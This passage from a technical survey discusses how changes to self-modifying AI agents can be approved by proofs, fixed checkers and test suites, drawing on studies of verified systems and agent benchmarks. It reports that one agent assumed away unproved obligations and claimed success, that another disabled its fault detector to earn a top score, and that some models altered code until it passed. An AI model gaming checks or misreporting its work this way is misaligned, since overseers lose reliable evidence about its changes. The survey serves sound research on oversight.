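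*A simple model of the Loebstacle* reduces the obstacle to a game played by a series of agents. Agent $A_n$ can quit, which is worth 0, explode, which is worth −10, or continue, which is worth $2^{-n}$ plus whatever the next agent's choice yields. Each agent takes the action for which Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the highest value. If no agent explodes, all of them should continue. But to prove that continuing is worth anything, $A_n$ has to show that $A_{n+1}$ won't explode. $A_{n+1}$ would explode only if PA proved that exploding pays best. That claim is false, but PA cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in PA, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. So $A_n$ quits, because it can always prove the value of quitting.

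Adding step 5 to $T$ as an axiom for every $P$ would make $T$ inconsistent, because with "0 = 1" as $P$, Löb's theorem gives a proof that 0 = 1. A formalism that comes too close to doing this can have a different fault, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. An agent that must press a button at some point, no matter when, may reason that it can wait, because its successor will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed later. If every version could rely on its successor's proofs, every version would have a proof that the button gets pressed later, and none would press it. In their model, naive designs either made this mistake or could not justify even obviously safe rewrites.

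A related trade-off arises even for a machine that has no successor. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) constructed an idealised machine that knows which program it is, but only by giving up the machine's knowledge that everything it knows is true.

### Proving the change without trusting later proofs

One reply is that an agent doesn't have to reason about its successor's proofs. A contributor to the online discussion *AI reflection problem* points out that the Gödel machine looks for a direct proof that replacing its whole program raises utility, and never replaces its proof verifier as a separate step. Such a proof could use any facts about the new code.

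This solves the problem for changes whose effects the incumbent can trace, as in the equality proofs in the previous section. It works less well for changes to the proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine could easily prove the benefit of making part of its searcher twice as fast. But a faster searcher is useful only because the machine will act on more proofs before its time runs out. To show that acting on those proofs raises utility, the incumbent apparently needs to know that what they prove is true, as in step 5.

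Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, shows how much a weaker requirement can achieve. It has eleven levels of proof checker. Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps of logic, such as substituting a term for a variable, and is simple enough for people to verify by reading. Each higher level accepts larger steps, and Level 11 resembles the automated provers that engineers use. Proofs at Level 11 are far shorter, but the checker's code is too complicated to trust on inspection.

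Before Milawa could switch to a new checker, the previous one had to accept a proof of this statement about it:

$$\text{if Level } n \text{ accepts a proof of } P, \text{ then a Level 1 proof of } P \text{ exists.}$$

Davis called this property fidelity. A new checker might accept, as a single step, replacing a term with an equal one everywhere in a formula. The fidelity proof shows how to expand any such step into basic ones. Once the old checker has accepted this proof, the new one can accept the large step without expanding it.

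Löb's theorem does not block this, because the conclusion of the statement is only that a Level 1 proof of $P$ exists, not that $P$ is true. All eleven levels prove the same theorems in the same logic and differ only in the length of their proofs, so the chain does not need weaker and weaker theories.

Davis used Level 11 to produce the fidelity proofs before anybody had reason to trust it. A program then translated the proof about each level into a form that the level below could check. Level 1 checked the proof about Level 2, Level 2 checked the proof about Level 3, and so on up to Level 11. A mistake in Level 11 could have produced a bad proof, but a lower level would have rejected it, so trusting Level 11 requires trusting only Level 1.

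Evidence that what Level 1 proves is true had to come from somewhere else. Davis relied on people reading the small checker. Magnus Myreen and Davis later proved the checker sound in HOL4, a different theorem prover with a stronger logic, and extended the proof down to the machine code.

An agent could use the same requirement to replace its own checker. The new checker would then approve an action only if the old one would also have accepted some proof for it, so anyone who accepted the old rules has the same grounds to accept the new ones. A checker that rejects every proof is also faithful, however, so the gate has to measure whether the new checker is faster or handles more proofs in the available time. Milawa is also a favourable case, because a person designed each level with its fidelity proof in mind.

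### Stronger theories and probabilities

Verifying Milawa in HOL4 is an instance of a general method, which is to reason about the successor in a stronger theory than the one it uses. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) applied this method to HOL4's own logic. They assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms cannot prove it exists. This let them build a model of the logic inside the logic, meaning a collection of objects that makes all its axioms true. Anything the logic proves must hold in the model, and they showed how to make a statement mean the same inside the model as outside. Together, these give a working version of the rule "if $P$ is provable, then $P$".

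The rule covers proofs that do not use the extra assumption, so a successor that also used it would need a stronger assumption. A few extra axioms may be acceptable for an agent that expects to replace its prover a few times, but each one becomes part of the trusted base, and nobody can verify it by testing.

Another approach gives up certainty. Paul Christiano's proposal, the subject of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, is a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. For every statement $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

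$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}\big(a < \mathbb{P}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1,$$

where $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is the system's internal name for $\varphi$. If it gives a statement a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that it does so. The strict inequalities leave just enough imprecision to avoid a version of the liar paradox.

An approval rule needs more than an account of what a system can know about its own beliefs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. It defines an agent at one moment as trusting itself at another if it would not prefer to modify its later self when given the chance. The paper assumes that the environment rewards an agent only for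 what it does, never for how it is built. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start, one action for every possible observation, never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a policy that includes self-modification is worth exactly as much as one that produces the same behaviour without it.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because such an agent has worked out every future action in advance, contrary to the Vingean principle. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they need a further assumption that it never gets stuck in a bad pattern of choices. In their example of such a pattern, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It earns \$10 for choosing green both times, \$5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. Demski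 and colleagues call the assumption that rules this out unjustifiable and say that the proof relies mostly on it.

Their theorems also give only the conditions under which an agent would not want to change itself. They don't show how to tell which of many proposed changes are improvements, which an approval step has to do. The fully formal version may not describe real systems either. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defended the work as the best available model of abstract reasoning about successors.

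### Leaving the checker unchanged

The simplest way to avoid proving a new checker sound is to keep the old one. A reader commenting on *Seeking collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling, asks whether research could assume a "fixed meta level" while everything below it grows more capable. They still expect the Löbian obstacle to matter for a system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence.

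A fixed checker allows more or less change around it depending on what it has to establish. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), a running program can change the rules of its own programming language. A change to the rule for applying functions takes effect only with a Lean proof that the new language is a conservative extension, meaning that it adds new behaviour and preserves the old. For example, a number cannot act as a function in the original language. The system accepts a change that makes `(2 3 4)` multiply the three numbers and return 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still returns 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof of conservative extension exists.

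Amin's system is a tower of interpreters, each running the one below it, with a gate between neighbouring levels. The policy a gate enforces can change too, but only through the gate one level up. Lean's kernel checks the proofs at every level, and no change in the tower affects the kernel.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a small fixed guard can be enough even when the proposer rewrites itself freely. In the model, an agent asks a teacher questions until it can compute all the answers alone. The agent can keep changing the program that chooses the questions, while the guard blocks questions that would yield nothing new and decides when the agent may stop asking the teacher. In one example, the unknown rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether the total is odd. The answers for 3 and 5 already determine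 the answer for 6, so the guard rejects 6 and asks about 1. The answers for 3, 5 and 1 together determine the rule for every number.

Here the guard relies on someone to supply a correct description of which rules are possible. Lu proves that no general procedure can derive such a description from arbitrary code.

### Lean agents that rewrite their own workflow

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (July 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested how much an agent could improve while Lean stayed fixed. The agent could rewrite its proof workflow, prompts and tools. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the program that checked proofs and kept score also stayed fixed. That program ignored the agent's own reports and verified each returned proof again against the original theorem.

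The starting agent made a single attempt at each proof and could not repair it. Over 15 generations, the system tried up to three new versions of the agent per generation on 76 problems. Once all the versions had solved a problem, the system replaced it with a new one, eventually choosing harder problems. On 244 separate test problems, the success rate rose from 12.7% to 45.1%, with most of the gain by generation 2, when it had reached 38.9%. When Li and colleagues kept the same 76 problems throughout, the better of the two agents they tested reached only 32.0%.

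The successful versions wrote a complete proof, gave Lean's error messages back to the model and tried again. They also used tools to check that the lemmas named in a proof existed, because the model often invented lemmas. But versions that allowed ten or twelve repair attempts scored poorly because long error histories made the model's replies time out or break off.

Progress stalled at breaking a hard theorem into smaller ones. Several versions planned to do this, then judged the change too large or risky. One late version did prove separate lemmas and try to combine them, but the lemmas often did not fit the final theorem. The scoring gave no credit for proved lemmas unless the whole theorem followed, so these versions lost to simpler ones. Goedel-Architect, an agent with a workflow designed by people, solves 99.2% of the same test set with a different model. Li and colleagues ran the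 experiment only once, so the exact gains could differ in a repeat.

Later versions kept a shortcut called `native_decide`, a Lean tactic that compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the answer. This enlarges the trusted base, because a proof that uses the tactic depends on Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel. The verifier's code never changed, but the agent moved towards proofs that rely on more of the surrounding software. The gate that Ye and colleagues used for speed improvements would have rejected such proofs, because it allowed only Lean's three standard axioms.

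A fixed checker also doesn't determine which new workflow is better. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan, 2026) examined five runs in which an agent edited a Lean workflow. Of the 79 edits that could be compared with the preceding version, 27 (34%) lowered the success rate. These edits couldn't make Lean accept an invalid proof, but they made the agent find fewer valid ones. Only trial runs on sample problems could reveal the decline, so the approval step for the workflow was a test suite, even though Lean checked every proof.

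Jiang and colleagues got better results by having the agent test its explanation of a recurring failure before editing. In one case, an agent kept raising and lowering the number of lemmas it retrieved, when the fault was that it ranked them badly. With 24 hours per run and three runs of each method, ordinary editing raised the success rate on 48 test problems from 29.4% to 49.4%, and editing with these diagnostic checks raised it to 71.2%.

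Keeping the checker fixed limits how fast the agent can run. Li and colleagues report that much of their running time went to long model calls and to compiling and checking proofs in Lean. Their agent was not allowed to improve the compiling or checking. To switch to a faster checker, an agent would first need something like Milawa's fidelity proof.

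## When a proved change is still wrong

A proof gate approves new code $f$ when a checker confirms a statement of the form

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x)).$$

Here $P$ is the condition that the `requires` lines place on the input $x$, and $Q$ is the condition that the `ensures` lines place on the output. A change can be wrong even when its proof is valid. The specification may be incomplete, so that $Q$ leaves out something that matters, or empty, so that code which does nothing useful satisfies it. The trusted base may also be faulty, because the compiler, the runtime, the hardware or an unverified library does not behave as the proof assumes.

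### Empty specifications

Suppose the specification for the trimming routine required only that the result fits the limit and keeps the original order:

```
ensures Total(r) <= limit
ensures IsSubsequence(r, m)
```

`IsSubsequence(r, m)` is true if deleting messages from `m` can produce `r`. A routine that always returns an empty list meets both conditions, since the list's total size is zero and deleting every message produces it. The proof is trivial and the routine is extremely fast, so a gate that checks for a proof and a measured speedup would accept it. The agent would then send the model an empty conversation at every step. An impossible `requires` line is just as bad, because if no input satisfies $P$, the statement at the top of this section is true of any code.

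The full Dafny specification from the section on formal proof rules out the empty list, because it allows exactly one result for each conversation.

That specification is still incomplete. If the user's fifth message tells the agent to leave the invoices alone, the routine treats it as an ordinary old message and drops it when the conversation gets long. The routine can also drop a tool call but keep its output. And if the harness counts characters while the model's limit is in tokens (the units of text a model reads), a list that meets the specification can still be too long. Proving that the new routine matches the incumbent would not help, because the incumbent has the same faults.

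Empty conditions also occur in published verified software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found one in Chapar, a verified database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. In a sample program, one user uploads a photo and then a post about it. A check was meant to confirm that anyone who sees the post can also see the photo, but it ran only if the post was there, and it tested only that the post was there. It could never fail, so it would have passed a database that lost the photo.

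Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that searches for weak specifications by disabling random parts of a verified program and running the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification doesn't require whatever the disabled part did. For the trimming routine, replacing the whole body with "return an empty list" would expose the weak specification immediately. Larger programs take more attempts, because several edits may have to match before the verifier accepts the result. In one verified system, the average ranged from 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function. When the tool finds a missing requirement, someone still has to decide whether it matters.

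### Incomplete specifications

The system in that experiment was IronFleet, which includes a library for running the same program on several machines so that it survives crashes. A network can deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's server discards the duplicate, although its specification does not require this. Fonseca and colleagues turned this feature off by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. An application that records bank deposits on the modified server could count one deposit twice.

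IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification lacks this guarantee but did not consider that a bug, because in their view linearizability, the standard property they had set out to prove, does not include it. Fonseca and colleagues disagreed, and added that the omission had not been obvious to them at first. Even these experts differed over what the specification should contain.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a much larger project. OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and the company Theorem, uses a Claude agent to prove that open-source libraries don't crash. Many libraries already have a fuzz harness, a small program that calls the library with random data to look for crashes. For each harness, OSS-Verify uses as its specification the statement that the harness never crashes on any input below 64 MB, so nobody has to write one. The project covered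 239 entry points in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

A fuzz harness typically calls the library in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. Lim and colleagues constructed an example in which the harness opens a stream of data, reads from it once and closes it. The library limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the size of the part not yet read. The two limits are equal for the first read, so the proof succeeds. But reading twice is also a normal use of the library, and if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

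Their solution is a harness that turns its input into any permitted sequence of library calls, so a proof covers every program that uses the library correctly. They built such harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as open challenges, because the proofs are harder. The prover has to reason about call sequences of any length and about the state the library keeps between calls.

An agent can also be proved to obey every rule about what it must never do and still fail at its job. In *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and Singh attach a formal condition to each call an agent makes to a language model. If the output violates the condition, the agent samples again, and if it keeps failing, it uses a simple fallback proved to meet the condition. This lets them prove that the whole agent follows the rules without proving anything about the model's weights. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, their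 agent broke none of the formal rules but completed 52.6% of the tasks.

### Faults outside the proved code

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reviewing and testing Chapar, IronFleet and a third system, Verdi. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to networks and disks | 11 | Mostly crashes and hangs, some lost or wrong data |
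| Specifications and checks | 2 | Faulty programs could pass |
| Verification tools | 3 | Tools passed incorrect programs or failed to run |
| The proved protocols | 0 | None |

The connecting code was only a few hundred lines long, but the proofs depended on it. Verdi saves a full copy of its data after every 1,000 events. The connecting code erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at that moment lost the data. An agent's harness contains a lot of connecting code, because it reads files, runs tools and waits for replies from a model.

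One of the tool bugs made IronFleet's build program approve everything it was given, including programs that asserted something false. The build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the line with the number of errors, which counts only errors in the code. It therefore missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because the published package contained incompatible libraries. An approval step can avoid this by approving a change only when it has positive confirmation that the whole check ran. Running the step regularly on a change it must reject would also reveal the fault.

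The table's zero for protocol bugs is the study's best evidence for proof. In a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 bugs in the corresponding code. They warn against comparing totals, since the verified systems were small research prototypes and the others were large products. But one of the 11 bugs in the table's first row occurred in code generated from Verdi's proved part. The proof did not cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

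Compilers show a similar pattern. In a 2011 study, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven were in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave like their source code. The bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong programs were in its unverified front end, which reads the source code, and none were in the proved optimisation stages. Two other bugs came from its description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the assembler, a separate program, rejected the resulting code.

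*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post from April 2026, describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. The tester removed all theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent searching for bugs would not assume there were none. The agent ran the library more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in the library's verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. It also found that a malformed file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

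Verifiers contain bugs too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that random testing led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. It also describes faults in commercial tools that companies rely on to approve hardware designs for production by comparing them with C programs. Bugs in Dafny's compiler are especially hard to notice because the verifier and human reviewers check only the source code. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that even Lean's small kernel had a flaw that let it accept proofs of false statements, and that a separately written checker also accepted such a proof. The kernel flaw was fixed in July 2026.

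These studies suggest concentrating tests on the boundary of the proved code and on the tools. The tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for these parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

### Specifications written by models

A self-changing agent often has no specification for the part it wants to change, and one it writes itself may be incomplete. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes a benchmark with formal specifications for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. Agents that received a correct specification solved many more tasks than agents without one. Agents that wrote their own gained nothing, because their specifications left out part of the behaviour that the bug report asked for. The correct specifications were also better than tests at finding errors, since the hidden tests missed about a quarter of the defects that verification caught.

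A formal specification can contain errors even when the requirement is short and precise. Breen and colleagues translated competition problems into Dafny, and a language model compared each of the 250 specifications with the original problem. It flagged 14 (5.6%) whose meaning needed correcting. Dafny had accepted all 250 as well-formed. The true rate may be higher, since the model could have missed some errors.

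*LiveFMBench* (2026) sorts errors in model-written specifications into conditions that are slightly wrong, missing or unwarranted, and gives examples that the verifier accepted. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) compares specifications before and after a model worked on them, to see whether the model had made any condition stronger or weaker. The proof becomes easier with either a weaker `ensures` line, which requires less of the output, or a stronger `requires` line, which excludes inputs that the code should handle.

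An automatic check can catch only some specifications that don't mean what the user intended. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a check that looks at whether a program's stated conditions refer to a named specification. It can reject a useful condition that someone wrote out in full, and it can accept a named condition that is always true. The paper therefore measures separately whether the verifier accepts a program and whether the specification means what the user intended.

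Models also change the program they are supposed to verify. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents asked to add annotations subtly altered the code until it passed. Existing checks compared the text and missed these edits, so the published success rates were too high. Such edits are easier to prevent than a weak specification, because the gate can compare the structure of the submitted program with the original, while a newly written specification has no trusted original.

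### Proof followed by other checks

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a project at the German company secunet that checked agent-written code in several ways. The agents, first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. The software included encryption functions, programs for secure network connections and a chat client. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed specifications, but wrote no code or proofs for these modules.

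SPARK's verifier proved 49,280 obligations, including 5,039 for a data structure that a person wrote for comparison. The proofs for the hash functions, AES encryption and one key-exchange method show that the code computes the right result. Those for the newer encryption schemes, designed to resist quantum computers, and for all the network protocols generally show only that the code runs without errors such as reading outside an array.

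Known-answer tests, which compare the output with published results for fixed inputs, revealed a fault in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, one of the newer schemes. The code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. It passed its proofs and the tests for the smallest size, and failed only the tests for the larger sizes.

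Interoperability tests, which connect the code to independently written software, found a fault in the program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them:

$$\text{hash}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, \text{id}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \text{hash}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \text{id}).$$

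All proofs passed, and the connection opened normally because opening it does not use the derived keys. But the first encrypted packet exchanged with OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH implementation, did not decrypt correctly. Connecting two copies of the agent's program would probably not have revealed the error, because both would have computed the same wrong key.

The timing tests check whether encryption code takes the same time for every secret key, since differences can reveal the key. Proofs about the code's output cannot show this, so Philipp turned two timing tools into a pass-or-fail gate. The paper gives no example of a fault this gate caught.

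Human review caught the agent avoiding the proof. When the agent could not prove some obligations in another encryption module, it had the verifier assume them and reported success. The supervisor banned this, but the agent later excluded code from proof in many places. Breen and colleagues reject all such exceptions automatically, which works for self-contained competition problems. That would not work here because some of the software has to open network connections, which SPARK cannot model, so the supervisor had to judge which exceptions were legitimate.

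The FrodoKEM and SSH faults were both in modules whose proofs covered only run-time errors. They show what a weak specification misses, but full proofs of those modules might have caught them. Philipp describes selected cases without counting the defects each check found, so the relative value of the checks remains unclear.

### How much people still have to read

The strongest claim for proof gates is that people only need to read specifications, because a machine checks everything else. OSS-Verify gives this some support. Its proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines, and Lim and colleagues say that essentially none need manual review. Specifications can also be short. One of lean-zip's main theorems takes a few lines and states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original.

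But a short theorem can leave a lot out. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this one without compressing anything. Ruling them out requires further statements about the compressed format, and a reviewer has to understand every definition those statements use. In OSS-Verify, the trusted definitions include the fuzz harness and formal descriptions of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs a program, so someone who reads only the final theorem cannot tell what it covers.

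Finding the proofs can also still take considerable effort. Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has shifted from how to prove something to what to prove. *VeriContest* (2026) found the opposite on competition problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems on its first attempt, but when given correct code and a correct specification, it proved only 48.5% of the programs after up to ten rounds of repair. The two results are compatible if OSS-Verify's agents can work on a proof for much longer, but then proofs take little human time and a lot of computing.

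Philipp reports that FrodoKEM took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable version and proof, a ratio of roughly 40 to 1. Counting the time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions, he puts the lower end at 20 to 1, and he calls this single comparison illustrative. Besides reading specifications, people had to choose the other checks, judge the exceptions to the proof requirement, and decide whether the chat client's interface was smooth and looked acceptable, since no specification covered those qualities.

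How much human review a proof can replace depends on the kind of change. A rewrite that should behave exactly like the current version needs no new specification, and one reviewed specification can cover many later rewrites, as it did for Amazon's s2n. A change meant to alter behaviour needs a new or amended specification, and someone has to read it and decide whether they want the new behaviour.

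## Test suites as the approval step

Many changes to an agent have no specification that a proof could use. Zhang and colleagues point out that the effect of a code-search tool, for example, depends on the model's training and on the task, so nobody can prove in advance that it will help. A test gate instead runs the changed agent on a set of inputs and accepts the change if the results meet a fixed rule, such as passing every test or scoring at least as well as the current agent.

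### What a test gate runs

A test consists of an input and a test oracle, which is used to check whether the output is right. The oracle can be a stored answer, a rule that every output must obey, or a second program that computes the same thing.

Software teams mostly use regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works, and new tests for the behaviour a change should add. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks from real software projects, uses both. Each task has one list of tests that fail on the old code and must pass after the change, and another of tests that already pass and must keep passing (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*).

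Agents also write tests for their own changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-editing agent built by Zhang and colleagues, once gave itself a tool that replaces text in a file only if it occurs exactly once. It added five tests, covering a normal replacement, text that isn't in the file, text that occurs three times, a missing argument and a missing file. Because the same agent wrote the tool and the tests, one misunderstanding could affect both.

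A property-based test runs the code on many random inputs and checks each output against a rule. For the trimming routine, the rules might be that the result fits the limit and still begins with the first message. If a change should not alter behaviour, the current version can supply the expected output. The gate then runs both versions on every generated conversation and compares the lists they return. Unlike a proof that the two versions always return the same output, this test covers only a sample of inputs, but it doesn't require translating the code into a language such as Lean.

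Benchmark tasks test the whole agent, for example by having it repair a bug in a real project. The score is the share of tasks it solves. An approval step needs tests of this kind for a new prompt or tool, to measure whether the agent works better with it. These tests are slow, and the same agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so its score varies. With 60 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the score is about 6.5 percentage points, so a candidate that scores five points higher than the current agent may be no better.

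### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine repeats the following steps. The task numbers are for its runs on SWE-bench Verified.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds one simple agent. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
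3. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it doesn't compile or can no longer edit a codebase, the system discards it.
4. A surviving agent attempts 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the best two so far, it attempts another 140.
5. The agent joins the archive with its score.

Every working agent enters the archive, whatever its benchmark score. The score only affects how likely the agent is to become a parent. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, so a gate that required each version to beat its parent would have ended that line. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system without an archive, so that it always changed its latest working version, a bad change made later improvements harder. Someone must still choose which version to deploy, and the score acts as the gate for that decision.

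In 2025, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds of edits by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In separate runs, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. By the end of 2025, the best agents had passed 78% on SWE-bench Verified.

Results on tests the search never used are better evidence that the changes were real improvements. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 14.2%. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 20.0%. The improvements also carried over to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the developed agent solved 59.5%.

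In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce a fault in which the model writes out invented tool results without running the tool. They scored each agent with a program that looked for signs of the fault in its logs. One agent earned the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing the fault. It had stopped the program from detecting it, although the instructions ruled out that kind of change. This agent ranked above another that had actually reduced the fault and scored 1.67. The agents could not read the detection program here, and Zhang and colleagues found that such results were more common when agents could read it.

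### Which code ran, and which faults the tests would notice

Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each condition. Adequacy is about which faults would make at least one test fail. A test can only reveal a fault in code that it runs, but it can run faulty code without checking anything the fault affects.

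The agent's faulty trimming routine, written here in Python, shows the difference. `messages(40, 40)` creates two distinct messages of size 40, and `in_order` checks that the result keeps the original order.

```python
def trim(m, limit):
    total, k = 0, len(m)
    while k > 0 and total + m[k-1].size <= limit:
        total += m[k-1].size
        k -= 1
    return m[k:]

def test_short_conversation():
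    m = messages(40, 40)
    assert trim(m, 100) == m

def test_long_conversation():
    m = messages(40, 40, 40)
    r = trim(m, 100)
    assert total_size(r) <= 100
    assert in_order(r, m)
```

The two tests run every line and end the loop in both possible ways, once because no messages are left and once because the next message does not fit. Line and branch coverage are therefore 100%, and both tests pass. But in the second test the routine drops the first message, which holds the user's instructions, and no assertion checks which messages remain. Adding `assert r[0] == m[0]` to the second test would make it fail.

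Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, measures a test suite's adequacy directly. A tool creates many mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one small deliberate fault in each, and runs the test suite on all of them. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make some test fail, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original, since no test could catch those.

A correct version of the routine starts its total at `m[0].size`, loops while `k > 1`, and returns `[m[0]] + m[k:]`. The two tests catch some changes to it and miss others:

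| Change to the correct routine | Do the tests catch it? | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Total starts at 0 | Yes | The output can exceed the limit |
| Returns `m[k:]` | Yes | The first message disappears |
| `<` in place of `<=` | No | A message that would exactly fit disappears |
| `k > 0` in place of `k > 1` | No | The first message can appear twice |
| Total starts at 0, `k > 0`, and returns `m[k:]` (the agent's version) | No | Long conversations lose the first message |

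A mutation tool that changes one symbol at a time would show that this suite is weak, because two of the small faults pass the tests. It would not produce the agent's version, which differs from the correct one in three places and looks like a sensible alternative design. The tests catch two of those differences when each occurs alone, but they miss the combination of all three.

Language models can write mutants that resemble such mistakes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write wrong solutions that would pass the existing tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 then wrote new tests to catch these mutants. Three models voted on whether each mutant behaved differently from the reference solution.

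Yu and colleagues also measured how much each kind of new test contributed. They ran the new tests on 30 leading agents' solutions that had passed the original tests. GPT-5's first set of new tests rejected at least one solution in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for relevant lines that had not yet run raised this to 198, and adding tests based on the mutants raised it to 251. The tests for unrun lines may have added so little because the first set already ran most of the relevant code. The mutants still revealed many faults that the assertions did not check for.

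### What a run without failures establishes

If the test inputs are a random sample of real use, passing them gives a limit on how often the candidate fails. Let $p$ be the chance that it fails on one randomly chosen input. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that $n$ passes leave plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

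A hundred tests without a failure therefore put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, and a thousand put it at about 0.3%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. With that limit, a routine that runs a million times a day could still fail 100 times a day.

Suppose 1% of an agent's conversations exceed the length limit, and the faulty trimming routine fails on exactly those. If the gate draws 100 real conversations at random and compares the candidate's output with the current version's, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of them exceeds the limit and the routine passes. With 300 conversations, the chance falls to 5%.

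A programmer who knows where the code branches would write one long conversation by hand and find the fault immediately. Tests chosen this way usually find faults much faster than random ones, but the 3/n limit does not apply to them, because they are not a sample of real use. The calculation also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. The two assertions in the long-conversation test above would pass on 30,000 random conversations, because the faulty routine's output always fits and keeps its order.

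### Why a proposer's changes are not a random sample

The 3/n limit also requires the candidate to be finished before anybody draws the tests. A proposer that can see the tests usually runs them, fixes whatever fails, and submits its change once everything passes. This removes the faults the tests can reveal and leaves the others. If a first draft has ten faults and the tests reveal nine, the submitted version passes every test but still contains the tenth.

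In the earlier formula, approval multiplies the odds that a change is good by $(1-r)/a$. If the proposer revises every change until it passes, good and bad changes all pass, so the false acceptance rate $a$ is 1 and the false rejection rate $r$ is 0. The multiplier is then 1, and the final pass adds no evidence about which changes are good. The tests still help the proposer remove faults, but the approval decision requires other evidence. Held-out tests, which the proposer can neither see nor change, can provide it, although they become weaker evidence if reused over many rounds.

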